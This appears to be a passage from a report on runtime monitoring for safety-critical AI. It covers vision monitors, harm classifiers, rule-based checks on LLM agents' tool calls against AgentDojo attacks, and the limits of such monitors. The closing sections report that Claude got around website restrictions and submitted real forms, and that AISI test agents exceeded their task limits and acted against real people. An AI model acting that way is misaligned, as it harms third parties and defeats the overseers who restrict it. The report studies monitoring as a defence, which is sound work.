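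Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared this approach with two others. They trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They built three monitors:

- An **operating-conditions monitor** checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for.
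- An **out-of-distribution monitor** measured four properties of each image, including its brightness and colour saturation, and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
- A **model-scope monitor** compared values inside the network with those it had produced when it detected runways correctly in training.

The last column of the table follows from the other three. It gives the share of errors among the images that the monitor accepted.

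| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they needlessly rejected 31% of all images. The component was only slightly more reliable on the images they accepted than it had been without them. A monitor that rejected images at random would leave the error rate at 20.2%, so on these images the out-of-distribution monitor was barely better than chance.

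The monitor reacted much more strongly when the researchers degraded the images. With the strongest change in brightness, it rejected every image, including the 39.5% that the network still read correctly. With a medium frosted blur, which hardly changes the four properties, it caught only about 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose a simple out-of-distribution method to illustrate the principle, and more complex ones may do better. They conclude that monitors like these still make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

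### Monitors that enforce a contract

A contract-based monitor checks whether the learned component's outputs follow a rule that engineers wrote in advance, rather than whether its inputs are unusual. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) applies this kind of monitor to a network that detects pedestrians for a simulated car. When the network classifies an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, the contract requires the network to keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

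Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios without giving any sign of it. The monitor detected 29 of those failures, or 93.5%, and raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In one case, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a nearby person had vanished without leaving the area. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

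These results are better than those for the runway monitors, but the test was easier. Yang and Wang measured the network's reliability largely by whether it followed the same rule that the monitor enforces, so the 93.5% is good evidence that the monitor applies its rule correctly but weaker evidence that the rule covers the danger. Although there were no false alarms in 100 scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

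The monitor missed two failures. In both, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the contract applies only to objects the network has recognised as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can check this in a simulator, where they know what every object is, but on the road the monitor would need its own way of recognising people.

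In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann acknowledge the same limit. The signals available to their monitor come from the aircraft itself and cannot include its true position.

### Classifiers for general-purpose AI

Many large language models now work as agents that send emails, make payments or edit files, and developers often build safeguards into the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these safeguards can help, but they consider separate checks more credible because a built-in safeguard shares the model's interpretation of the situation. An error in how the model interprets a request is therefore likely to affect the safeguard too.

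One separate check is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. An input classifier screens each request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier screens the answer before the user receives it. A classifier is also a learned component, so the system is guarded by a check that has not itself been assured.

Even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than correct ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 1,000 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 95 would have done.

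*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that an enforcement system Meta uses in production cut successful attacks by 90%, to 1.75% of attempts, in AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. These figures apply to the attacks in the test, and real attacks may be different.

### Rule-based checks on agents' actions

An agent's actions are often easier to check than its words, because each action is a call to a particular tool with particular details. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used the temporal logic of runtime verification to write five general rules. One says that an agent may do something destructive, such as deleting a file, only after someone has approved it:

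□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

The symbol ∀*a* means "for every action *a*", and ◆ means "at some earlier time". The researchers applied the rules to recordings of agents in AgentDojo, including 1,931 successful attacks and 123 runs without an attack.

| Type of task | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
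| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules flagged nearly every attack, but also most of the legitimate work. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every payment as unapproved. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general work better for choosing runs for people to review than for blocking actions automatically.

A monitor also has to detect an attack in time to prevent harm. In 52.4% of the attacks, the agent violated a rule before the final harmful action. In another 17.7%, the harmful action was itself the first violation, so a monitor would have to block it immediately. In the remaining 29.9%, the agent violated no rule.

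*NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor with nine fixed rules, a risk score and a median delay of only 0.205 milliseconds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.949 on the developers' own synthetic examples. The score fell to 0.591 on a test in which harmful and harmless tasks used the same tools. If a monitor with an F1 score of 0.591 caught every harmful action, 58% of its alarms would be false.

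Computing time is therefore a minor drawback compared with the work that the agent fails to finish. *Soteria* (2026) combines a monitor with a check of the agent's plan before it starts. In five runs of an airline customer service test, the agent never broke a specified rule, but its average score for completing tasks within the rules was only 50.8%. With more attempts at planning, it completed 60.0% of the tasks.

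The survey of agent safety found a similar gap. Monitors intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but blocking an action does not give the agent a good alternative, and in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks can increase, rather than reduce, the number of tasks an agent completes. It tested small programs that compare an agent's proposed action with the contents of a database. These programs helped because they stopped the agent from silently corrupting records it needed later.

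### Can engineers specify the hazard?

All of these monitors need a definition of what to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby think a realistic hazard analysis is feasible for an AI system with one function, although it may need new methods. Engineers can consider what an incompetent or malicious person could do in the same job. They can also remove some hazards by limiting the function. For example, a medical advice service does not need to query its LLM about chemical weapons, so its developers can block the subject.

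A general-purpose model has no such limits, and the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A user who asks an LLM to rewrite an essay may be improving their English or committing plagiarism. The monitor receives the same text in both cases. Like the train's monitor with the insensitive speed sensor, it cannot treat them differently without more information.

General principles such as "do no harm" do not solve this problem, because a monitor would need an accurate model of the situation to apply them. The principles may also conflict with one another. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such principles can provide only weak assurance. They recommend that developers of general-purpose models let other companies attach their own external checks, designed for each application.

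The hazard is easier to specify if a conventional program can check the result. If an LLM writes a schedule, the program can check that nobody has to be in two places at once. The check does not depend on how the LLM produced the schedule, just as the check in Certified Control does not depend on how the controller found its evidence.

For agents, engineers can often have the monitor check for unauthorised actions instead of harmful ones. A monitor can check whether someone approved the deletion of a file, but not whether deleting it is a good idea. This works only if the system keeps a trustworthy record of approvals, times and sources of information. Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard record with twelve fields for this. A person can still approve a harmful action by mistake, and a rule about approvals cannot detect harm that lies in the meaning of a message.

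### Monitoring and restriction

When engineers cannot specify a hazard, they can restrict what the system is able to do. This works even for actions that nobody thought to prohibit. For example, a drone without a motor does not need a geofence, and an agent without internet access cannot submit a form on a real website.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes a recent example. The AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. The company suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October 2026. *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026) reports that it was also improving its monitoring.

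The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, combined the two approaches after an incident of its own. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of the tests before resuming most of its evaluations.

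There are good reasons not to rely on monitoring alone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques for monitoring AI are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

Restricting internet access makes a test less realistic. AISI had given its agents access because a real attacker would have it. Many customers also want agents that can use the internet, so developers have to allow those agents some access and monitor how they use it.
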